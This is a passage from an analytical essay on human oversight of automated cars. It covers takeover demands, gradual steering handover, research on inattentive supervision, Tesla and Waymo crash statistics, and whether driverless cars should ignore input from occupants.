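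Giving every driver more time also has drawbacks. Drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, and Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the lead time grows but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. Researchers recommend lead times of 5 to 15 seconds. Across ten of their studies, drivers first acted after about 2.65 seconds, which left them an average of 6 more seconds of the recommended lead time.

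Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive lead time, in which the car predicts how long the driver will need to take over and adds a buffer. If a camera detects a phone in the driver's hand, for example, the car would ask sooner. This could work well for a motorway exit that the car can predict minutes ahead, but it cannot help with a crash that comes into view 150 metres away.

### The transition demand

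UN Regulation 157 calls the takeover request a "transition demand". For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

The car keeps driving during a takeover demand, although it may slow down. It must make the alert more insistent within four seconds. If the driver has not taken over, the car may begin to stop no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started, unless a severe failure requires an immediate stop. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over while the car slows.

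The distance the car needs for this sequence is

*D* = *vT* + *v*² / (2*b*),

where *v* is its speed, *T* the waiting time and *b* the braking rate. At 130 km/h, with a ten-second wait and braking at 4 metres per second squared, *D* is 361 + 163 = 524 metres, and the car comes to rest about 19 seconds after the demand. A person who took 25.7 seconds would find the car already stopped, with no crash caused by their delay.

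Few onboard sensors can reliably identify a hazard 524 metres away. The full sequence therefore suits limits that are marked on the car's map or can be predicted from the weather. For a sudden obstacle, the regulation requires the system to brake or steer by itself. A car that met the rules could not rely on the driver to respond to the crash in Gold's experiment.

To catch drivers who fall asleep, the regulation also requires the car to find at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep without triggering any earlier detection could travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car began to stop. The automation keeps driving during this time, so the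 main danger is a fault that the driver is expected to notice.

A stopped car on a fast road is a hazard. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier modelling in which 7.7% to 16.2% of handovers ended in an automatic stop. Those percentages depend on assumed reaction times, so they are not a forecast for real cars. But if they are roughly right, cars would regularly stop in front of a roadworks site that triggers a request in every passing Level 3 car.

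### What Level 3 cars on sale have shown

Few drivers have received a transition demand from a car they own. Honda leased about 100 cars with a Level 3 traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes won German approval for its Drive Pilot at the end of 2021 and brought it to Nevada and California in 2023. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), Drive Pilot worked only up to 64 km/h, in congested traffic on mapped motorways, by day and in good weather. Mercedes raised the German limit to 95 km/h in 2025. The option cost 5,000 to 9,000 euros in Germany, or 2,500 dollars a year in the United States.

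Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class, unveiled in January 2026, and the revised EQS. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company would concentrate on supervised driving and then go directly to Level 4, which he does not expect in production cars until after 2030. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW has dropped Level 3 from the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, although development continues. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 and shelved it before it went on sale, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

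China's government opened the way for Level 3 and 4 trials in November 2023, and Xu and colleagues list seven manufacturers with Level 3 test licences, including BYD. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, for use on limited stretches of road.

The European withdrawals are evidence about cost and usefulness more than about safety. A manufacturer has to pay for backup equipment and accept more liability, while the customer gets a feature that works mainly in traffic jams. None of these companies seems to have published how quickly or how well its customers took over. Even if they had, the data would come mostly from easy handovers, because a car at 64 km/h covers only 178 metres in ten seconds and can then stop gently in another 40 metres. Success at that speed would not show that people can take over at twice the speed.

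### Handing over the steering gradually

Most systems hand over the steering all at once or fade out the motor's force at a fixed rate. Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, built a system that waits for evidence that the driver can cope. A camera system checks whether the driver is paying attention to the road. The car also estimates how stiff the driver's arms are, because relaxed muscles suggest the driver is not ready to steer.

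From these two signs the system rates the driver's ability as low, medium or high, and sets the largest share of the steering they may have at 30%, 60%, or 90 to 100%. The driver's actual share is

α = min(α_max, *T*_driver / *T*_needed),

where α_max is that limit, *T*_driver is the torque the driver applies, and *T*_needed is the torque that would keep the car on its planned path. Suppose a bend needs 2 Nm and a driver with a medium rating applies 0.8 Nm. Their share is 40%, and the automation supplies the rest.

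While the driver's share is below 60%, the wheel pushes the driver's hands in the direction the car needs to go. Above 60%, it makes only small corrections. The handover is complete when a driver with a high rating has kept their share between 90% and 100% for 1.5 seconds.

Twenty-six people tried the system on a test site in a modified sport utility vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). They read news on a phone until the alert, then took over in a bend or during a lane change. Each also used a version in which the automation's torque faded at a fixed rate. Compared with that version, the system reduced average takeover time from 8.0 to 4.4 seconds in the bend and from 7.9 to 4.4 seconds in the lane change, about 45% each. (Lv and colleagues give 51% for the bend, which does not match their averages.) Steering also varied less between drivers.

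The measure favours the new system, however. Lv and colleagues stop timing once the driver's share has stayed near 100%, and the guiding torque is designed to push that share to its limit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wheel moving the driver's hands rather than from the driver understanding the road faster. The participants also knew that an alert was coming, and none faced an emergency. On a straight road the needed torque is close to zero, so the share is hard to calculate and the system would need another test of readiness.

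A broader objection to gradual handover is that it blurs who is driving. For several seconds the person and the computer both steer, and a driver who feels the car respond smoothly may believe they have full control when they have only 60%. If the car then leaves its lane, neither the driver nor an investigator can easily tell whose steering caused it.

The equations in Lv's system make this worse. The automation calculates the torque needed and supplies that amount minus whatever the driver and the guiding force contribute, so the total always equals the calculated torque. If the driver in the bend saw debris and applied an extra 1 Nm to avoid it, the automation would subtract 1 Nm and the car would stay on its line. The driver gradually takes on more of the effort but cannot change the path until the handover is complete.

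A designer could keep the guidance but let a firm pull on the wheel take effect at once, and a display could show that the car remains responsible until it signals otherwise. This would suit a planned handover in light traffic, but not a car whose steering or sensors have just failed, because Lv and colleagues assume that the automation still works and can calculate the right path.

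## Can a supervising driver step in without a warning?

Unlike a fallback-ready user, a driver in supervised mode cannot wait for a takeover request, because the car can make a mistake without warning. The driver has to notice that something is wrong, judge that the system will not correct it, and act in time. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at a phone and noticed too late, but a driver who is watching the road can also fail to act.

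### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why people supervise machines badly, is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. It describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators then have to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and also watch the machine.

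Operators who only monitor a process lose the skills they need to take it over. Without practice, their timing and their sense of how much to adjust the controls get worse, so an expert who has monitored one for months may handle it like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

Taking over also requires knowing what the process is currently doing. According to Bainbridge, operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out. An operator who must act at once doesn't have time to do that.

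Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, writes that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Finally, Bainbridge argues that a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore cannot verify each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

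Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. A lane-centring system might steer against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre until it reaches its torque limit. A driver steering by hand would feel the pull much earlier. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Some of this applies less to cars. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is for displays on which very little happens, and a road gives a driver more to look at. A driver can also see whether the car is in its lane without understanding how the software chose its path. But a driver often has much less time to react than a plant operator. Bainbridge argues that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

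Today's supervising drivers learned to drive by hand, just as the first people to monitor automated plants had run them manually. Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack those skills. One Uber driver in San Francisco estimates that he uses FSD about 95% of the time, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). If he works 40 hours a week, he drives by hand for about two of them. This is probably enough to keep an experienced driver in practice, but someone who started out with FSD might never have built the skill.

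### The thousandth stop sign

The safety engineer Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, applies Bainbridge's argument to cars now on sale. He imagines a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver would not trust it and would be ready to brake at every sign. But after a car has stopped correctly at 999 signs in a row, which takes about 100 days at ten signs a day, its driver has learned to trust it, and hardly anyone will be ready to brake when it drives through the next one.

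Suppose that, over 1,000 stop signs, an unreliable car makes 500 mistakes and a reliable car makes one. If the unreliable car's driver catches all but one in 1,000 mistakes and the reliable car's driver catches only half, each driver misses an average of 0.5. The two cars therefore run the same number of stop signs on average, even though the reliable car's software makes 1/500 as many mistakes. These figures are invented, and the real outcome depends on how quickly drivers relax as the system improves.

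Koopman also distinguishes limitations from misbehaviour. A driver can plan around a clear limitation, such as when a system never responds to traffic lights. He argues that a car that stops at most lights may be more dangerous, because its driver can't tell which ones it will miss. Misbehaviour includes a sudden swerve that an ordinary driver could not correct in time. Koopman classes this as a design defect, regardless of how attentive the driver was.

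The stop-sign example is a thought experiment, but researchers in Sweden have tested the same idea with real drivers and a car that worked well for half an hour.

### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reactions of 76 drivers from two experiments that Victor and colleagues published in 2018. The drivers sat behind the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural-road test track near Gothenburg. The car seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. The Volvo followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic.

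Sixteen participants received written instructions, and the other 60 had more detailed classroom training. The researchers told all of them to supervise continuously, explained that they could steer or brake at any time, and warned them that the system could not handle some situations, such as objects in the lane.

A test leader watched each driver on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road. The first reminder was a message on the instrument display, and later ones could add a sound or a red icon. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They received a message if they let go for more than five seconds, and a sound as well after ten.

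After 30 minutes, an inflatable car or a garbage bag lay in the lane ahead. Drivers could first see it from 206 metres away, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The lead car then blocked their view until it swerved aside, when the object was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. At 70 km/h, a driver who braked hard (at 8 metres per second squared) within 1.9 seconds of the swerve could still have stopped in time.

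Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Hands not required | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the drivers who crashed braked, about half never began to steer, and a third never had their hands on the wheel in the final seconds. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not steer earlier than the others. The study could have missed a moderate benefit because the groups were small, and a hand on the wheel might help more when the car steers the wrong way. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers corrected a drifting car more successfully when the system made them hold the wheel after they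 ignored reminders.

The results show that a driver can look straight at an object and still wait for the car to deal with it. About 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them about its limits. An eye-tracking camera would have rated almost all of them as attentive in the last two seconds before the crash.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers judge danger by how fast an object grows in their view, and that those who expect the car to respond let the object grow larger before they act. Drivers with high trust began steering a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. This fits the explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

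Attention earlier in the drive was still linked to crash risk. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, and drivers who responded slowly to reminders were also more likely to crash. High trust may have led these drivers to look away more, or looking away may have given them less chance to learn what the car could do.

The drivers rated their trust after the event, so hitting the object may have changed their answers. None of the 76 faced the same object while driving manually, so it is unclear how many would have hit it anyway. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual and automated driving in a simulator, using other hazards. Drivers supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than they did in manual driving and came closer in time to a collision.

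### What monitoring measures

A driver monitoring system checks for signs that someone is ready to drive, such as force on the steering wheel or the direction of their gaze. It cannot measure whether the driver has understood the scene or what they expect the car to do next.

A month-long field study by IIHS, the insurers' research institute, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows the weakness of torque sensing. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which at the time relied only on the wheel sensor. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the drivers received 3,858 attention warnings in just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. For about half of these warnings, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel.

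Drivers usually responded to the warnings within about three seconds, and the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64% between the first and fourth weeks. But the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, and drivers spent more of the time around each alert looking away, doing something else or with both hands off the wheel. They had learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but had not become more attentive. There were only 14 drivers, so one person can have a large effect on these figures. For example, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 cases in which someone ignored the whole sequence of warnings and lost the use of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

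A companion study gave 29 people a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with its partial automation on than when driving by hand. The group that used the latest version of the software was distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* suggests that extensive driving on roads where the system performs well may have made this group distracted sooner, which is what we would expect from Koopman's example.

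Tesla has far more data from its newer, mainly camera-based monitoring. *Article 39*, the evidence Tesla compiled to seek exemptions from European rules, covers 513 million lane changes by FSD in North America. In 2.5% of them, the car had given the driver a monitoring warning in the previous seven seconds, and in 0.6% it had prompted the driver to look at the road. Tesla takes these low percentages as evidence that drivers were highly attentive, but 2.5% is still almost 13 million lane changes. The figures also come from the monitoring system itself, so any inattentive driver it failed to detect counts as attentive.

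Some people deliberately get around driver monitoring or use supervised automation to get home drunk. Koopman argues that manufacturers should design for foreseeable misuse, for example by detecting impaired drivers and withholding the automation from them, because blaming a driver after a crash does not prevent more crashes.

The Swedish experiment suggests that recording how quickly a driver responds to reminders could help, since slow responses were associated with crashing even though gaze in the final seconds was not. Giving drivers something to do may also help. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which drivers whose cars let them make small steering corrections without the automation switching off were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Their behavior on the road may differ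 from their answers.

Adding mistakes to the automation would be a poor way to keep drivers alert. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate for this purpose because operators would stop trusting it.

### When the driver stops responding

A fatal crash can develop in a few seconds, while a driver whose mind has wandered may need tens of seconds to understand the situation again. Koopman therefore argues that a car should start reducing the risk as soon as it detects inattention. It should alert the driver and drive more cautiously until they are paying attention again. If they do not respond, it should come to a safe stop.

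Slowing down helps even before the driver reacts. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second but only 33 metres from 20. A larger gap to the vehicle ahead would also give the driver more time.

Tesla's system escalates its warnings, tells the driver to take over immediately, and slows to a complete stop if they do not. This is much safer than switching off and leaving nobody steering, as reportedly happened to Waymo's sleeping test driver. But stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that had come to a complete stop on freeways before the impacts. Whatever made those cars stop, a supervised system should move to the shoulder if it can do so safely, and otherwise should at least slow gradually with its hazard lights on.

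A car should also avoid optional manoeuvres while its driver is not watching. Tesla asked European regulators for an exemption so that FSD could start manoeuvres regardless of the driver's detected state or any warning on display. It cited lower rates of collisions and emergency braking during FSD's lane changes than during manual ones. Finishing a half-completed lane change makes sense, because stopping between lanes is dangerous. But if the car starts one merely to overtake a slower car while the driver is looking away, it gives up the human check that supervised mode depends on.

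### How Tesla and its critics count crashes

Inattentive supervision may still be safer than manual driving if the system rarely needs help. Tesla reports that cars with its Hardware 4 computer drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD in North America in 2025. It says their major collision rate with FSD was 69% lower on arterial roads, 50% lower on urban collector roads and 40% lower on local roads than the rate for manually driven Teslas with features such as automatic emergency braking.

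Other figures look much less favourable, partly because they count different things.

| Comparison | Crashes counted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, FSD against manual driving | Mostly crashes that trigger an airbag or similar device | Miles in each mode, by type of road |
| Tesla, US average | Vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed | All vehicle miles in the United States |
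| Insurance data | Claims | Insured vehicles, with the system on or off |
| Fortune, Tesla robotaxis in Austin | 14 crashes | 800,000 robotaxi miles |

According to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. This sensibly includes crashes in which the driver takes over at the last moment. But drivers in Merat's simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. If a driver takes over clumsily and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual, which makes FSD look better and manual driving look worse. How often this happens is unknown.

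The comparison with the US average is weaker. Tesla estimates that average at one major collision per 660,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). If one car needs towing after a crash and the other has a dented bumper, the national figure includes both, but Tesla might not include the dented car in its own count. This makes the national rate look worse. Crashes that nobody reports to the police make it look better, and Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could skew the average either way. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office questioned Tesla's claim of "85% less crashes", which relies on a revised method.

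Comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids that problem, but the comparison can still be biased because drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla says its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, congestion, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Suppose FSD and manual driving are equally safe, with one crash per 4 million miles in easy conditions and one per 500,000 miles in hard ones. If 95% of FSD miles but only 80% of manual miles are easy, FSD's crash rate will be 44% lower even though it is no safer. A difference in conditions of that size could explain the result on local roads, but explaining the 69% on arterial roads would require a larger one.

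EVWire (2026) reports Tesla's figures for a smaller but more recent comparison, from five European countries between 10 April and 26 July. FSD had no collisions in 41.9 million kilometres on highways, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 in 429.3 million. Tesla also reported six FSD collisions on other roads. At the manual rate, FSD would have had between eight and nine highway collisions, and the probability of having none would be about 1 in 5,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, but some of it could be because early customers used FSD mostly in easy conditions.

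*Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) repeats Fortune's figure of one crash per 57,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis, which is about eight times the average US crash rate. This figure does not measure how well owners supervise FSD. Robotaxis drive in a city, whereas 63% of FSD's North American miles in 2025 were on highways, and Fortune's count is not limited to crashes that trigger an airbag.

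Using insurance claims avoids the problem of choosing which miles to count. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's partial automation brought no further benefit. But claims also include crashes that happen when the system is off. If a driver used a system during driving that accounted for a fifth of their crash risk, and it cut that risk by 40%, total claims would fall by only 8%. The Nissan system is also much less capable than FSD, so the result does not refute Tesla's figures.

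Individual crashes show how supervision can fail but not how often. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports cases found in federal records, where redactions limit what the public can learn about them. NHTSA is separately investigating FSD running red lights and driving against traffic. It initially identified six crashes at red lights, four of which caused injuries. The agency is examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

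Tesla's data make it plausible that supervised driving with FSD has fewer serious crashes per mile than manual driving, but they do not reliably show how much of the difference comes from the system, the driver's supervision or the choice of trips.

### What would show that two are safer than one

A person and a computer can correct each other. The system can brake for a stopped car while the driver is checking a mirror, and the driver can recognise a police officer's hand signal that the system misreads. For the arrangement to reduce crashes,

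*s* × *m* + *o* < *h*.

Here *s* is the number of dangerous mistakes the system makes per million miles, and *m* is the share of those mistakes that the driver fails to correct before a crash. The term *o* is the number of crashes per million miles that the driver causes by overriding the system when it was right, and *h* is the crash rate when the same person drives the same trips by hand with emergency braking on.

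Suppose *h* is 0.5 and *o* is zero. If the system makes ten dangerous mistakes per million miles, the driver must correct more than 95% of them. If it makes one, the driver must correct more than half. A better system can therefore work with a less attentive driver, but only if the driver's attention declines more slowly than the system improves. To show this, Tesla or an independent researcher would have to follow drivers for months and report how many serious mistakes they caught and missed, and how both numbers changed with experience.

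A randomised trial would avoid selection bias. Tesla could offer FSD to a random half of willing owners and then count every serious crash in both groups, whichever mode the car was in. If serious crashes happen once every 2 million miles, detecting a 20% reduction would take roughly 1.4 billion miles. That is about a twentieth of the mileage in Tesla's North American data for 2025, so the fleet is large enough.

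The benefit also depends on the driver and the system making different mistakes. Tesla has promoted FSD to older people, including in a video of a 93-year-old owner. Older drivers may gain more from the automation because their own crash risk is higher, but they may also be slower to correct it. Osmonbekov cites a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. If FSD also fails at red lights, the driver and the system could miss the same signal. A trial should therefore report results by age and type of crash as well as an overall average.

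The term *o* is the hardest to estimate. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). An override before a crash can be a mistake or a correct response that came too late. To tell which, investigators would have to simulate what the car would have done without the driver's input, much as Volvo simulated its own braking system after the Tempe crash.

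## Should a fully autonomous car ignore the person in the driver's seat?

A supervised car has to accept some mistaken overrides because its driver is the only protection against the system's mistakes. A fully autonomous car does not rely on anyone inside it, so its designer can lock out the steering wheel and pedals for the whole trip. Whether this is safer depends on who touches the controls during the trip and what the system was about to do at that moment.

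### The case for lockout

The first reason to ignore the person is that they may not be watching the road. In experiments, people who knew that a takeover request might come still took 2.7 seconds on average to respond, and a passenger has no duty to respond. Someone who looks up from a film because the car has swerved has missed what led to the swerve. They might see a lorry close on the left and steer away from it into a cyclist they never saw.

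Many passengers in driverless cars cannot drive, because these cars are most useful to people who are blind, too young or drunk. If the steering wheel works, a drunk passenger who grabs it controls the car, whatever the law says about doing so.

A driverless car can receive input when nobody is trying to drive. A bag can fall against the wheel, a child can climb into the front seat, or an angry passenger can pull the wheel. A human taxi driver can push the passenger's hand away, but a driverless car has only its interlock to block the input.

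The last premise is that the system is usually right. If it crashes much less often than people do, the person is more likely to be wrong when the person and the system disagree.

The first three premises describe many passengers, but not, for example, a sober, licensed owner who has been watching the road. A car with a seat sensor and a cabin camera can detect some of these conditions. The fourth premise has a gap because a system can be right in 9,999 of every 10,000 moments and still be wrong in many of the moments when an attentive person reaches for the wheel, since attentive people reach for it when something looks wrong. Lockout is justified only if the system is usually right at those moments, which is a stronger claim than that it rarely crashes.

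### The case against lockout

A car that detects its own fault can stop without help, but some faults go undetected. TuSimple's truck carried out an old steering command as if it were current. Uber's car in Tempe tracked a woman for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. Backup steering and brakes do not help in such cases because they would carry out the same wrong decision.

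A person may notice something the system has missed. TuSimple's safety driver took the wheel in time to limit the damage. If the controls had been locked, the truck would have kept turning. A passenger might see that the water across the road is deep, or hear someone shout that a child has fallen behind the car. With the controls locked, the passenger can't act on that knowledge unless the car offers another way to do so.

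The best examples for this case involve test drivers, which weakens it. TuSimple's driver was trained, awake and paid to expect failures, and the truck was a prototype. An ordinary passenger would be less likely to correct a failure in time, and a mature system should fail less often.

The objection is also stronger for braking than for steering. Braking for no reason may cause a rear-end collision, but unnecessary steering can put the car in front of oncoming traffic. A designer could therefore let an occupant demand a stop at any time but not let them steer.

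### The break-even rate

Both sides are making claims about numbers. Let *d* be the share of inputs that come when the system is about to crash, and *e* the share of those crashes that accepting the input prevents. Let *c* be the share of all other inputs that cause a crash if the car accepts them. If *H*₁ is the average harm of a prevented crash and *H*₂ the average harm of a caused one, accepting input is safer when

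*d* × *e* × *H*₁ > (1 − *d*) × *c* × *H*₂.

Take 1,000 inputs, with invented figures. Ten come when the system is about to crash, and accepting them prevents six of the ten crashes. The other 990 come when the system is driving safely. If 1% of those cause a crash, accepting input causes 9.9 crashes to prevent six, so refusal is safer. If only 0.5% do, it causes 4.95, and acceptance is safer. When all crashes are equally severe, the break-even rate is

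*c* = *d* × *e* / (1 − *d*) = 6 / 990 ≈ 0.61%.

The break-even rate can change greatly with the severity of the accidents involved. In their simulation of driving modes, Ríos Insua and colleagues scored a collision at −100 and a skid at −10, values they chose by hand. If unwanted input mostly caused skids and accepted input prevented collisions, those scores would raise the break-even rate tenfold, from 0.61% to about 6%. If unwanted steering caused head-on crashes and the system's own mistakes were mostly low-speed bumps, the rate would fall well below 0.61%.

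Nobody seems to have measured *d*, *e* or *c* for passengers. Takeover experiments come closest to measuring *e*, but their participants knew they might have to drive. Crash statistics limit how large *d* can be because they show how often the system gets into trouble, but they don't show how often a passenger reacts to it. *c* is the least known of the three. A company that tests with safety drivers could estimate all three for trained people by simulating every takeover twice, once with the driver's input and once without.

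### How often robotaxis crash

The best independent figures come from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places over the same period. Companies must report even very minor crashes, so the researchers kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 22% of the 736 crashes in which any company's automation was engaged on a public road. Of the remaining crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates.

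Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by March 2026 covered 220.6 million driverless miles.

| Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (IIHS, 2021–2024) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed (Waymo) | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

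Waymo's human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts the injury figure for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. These adjustments help explain why its human rate for injury crashes alone is almost as high as IIHS's rate for all police-reportable crashes. The adjustments are reasonable, but they partly determine the size of the reduction Waymo reports. Even so, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's result.

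The advantage varies by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. It could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. Analysts also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The claim that "the system is usually right" is therefore well supported for Waymo's service in its current cities, but much less so for a customer's car from another manufacturer.

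These rates also compare computers and people who each drive the whole trip. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a sober, attentive person would do better than that average, but a passenger who takes the wheel halfway through a manoeuvre may do far worse.

The figures still allow a rough estimate of *d*. Suppose the average trip is five miles and somebody touches the controls once in 1,000 trips. A million trips would then include 1,000 inputs and, at Waymo's rate, between three and four injury crashes. Even if an alert occupant reacted before every one of those crashes, *d* would be only about 0.36%. If accepting the input prevented 60% of them, refusal would be safer if more than about 0.21% of the other inputs, or one in 470, caused an injury crash.

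The true threshold is probably lower, because an occupant can do little about many of these crashes. Of the 142 injury crashes that Waymo lists by type, 73 were front-to-rear collisions, a category that includes other drivers rear-ending its cars.

The same calculation gives a break-even rate of almost 6% for Tesla's robotaxis, using Fortune's figure of one crash per 57,000 miles. Fortune's count includes crashes without injuries, which exaggerates the contrast, but the case for lockout is clearly stronger when the system is safer. The estimate also depends on how often people touch the controls by accident. If they did so ten times as often, the break-even rate would fall to roughly a tenth of its value.

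### Mountain View, October 2018

One crash shows that *c* is not zero even for a professional driver. On 19 October 2018, a Waymo test van was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. According to Waymo's account in the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), a box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car on the van's left began to move into the van's lane to get around it. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to change lanes to the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The motorcycle and the van's right rear corner collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

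According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the system had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle and had correctly predicted what each would do. In the company's simulation, the van slowed, moved slightly within its lane and avoided a collision.

The claim is plausible, since slowing from 21 mph is easy and the van's sensors covered the area behind it. But Waymo ran the simulation itself and had an obvious interest in the result. TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* objects that the company released no data that others could use to test the claim. A simulation also has to assume how the other driver would have reacted to a van that stayed in its lane.

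If Waymo is right, lockout would have prevented this injury. The driver was awake, trained and watching the road, so a test of alertness would not have stopped the override, but he did not know what was in the lane behind him. A passenger who had been looking at a phone would know even less. One crash is not enough to estimate *c* and *e*, which would require a count of all the takeovers that did no harm and of those that prevented a crash.

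### Where an occupant might have helped

Several robotaxi failures from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a person in the driver's seat should be able to override the car. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped school bus. Austin's school district reported 19 similar cases, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Flashing lights on a school bus are hard for an attentive adult to miss, and pressing the brake would have been enough to stop the car.

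On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. A licensed occupant could have driven a stopped car out of the way, and handing over the controls at that point would have carried little risk.

In June 2025, during the first days of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, a passenger filmed a car leaving a left-turn lane and travelling on the wrong side of the road. Someone in the driver's seat could have steered it back, but only if the car had accepted steering input while moving, which is also when a mistaken input does the most damage.

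In other crashes, nobody inside the car could have done better. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and estimated with its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. To do better than the car, a passenger would have had to notice the child, reach the brake and press it in less time than the car took to respond.

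Occupants could have dealt with both the school-bus and the power-cut failures if the car had let them order it to stop and had released its controls once stationary. They would not have had to steer at speed, when mistakes are most dangerous.

### Designs between obeying and ignoring

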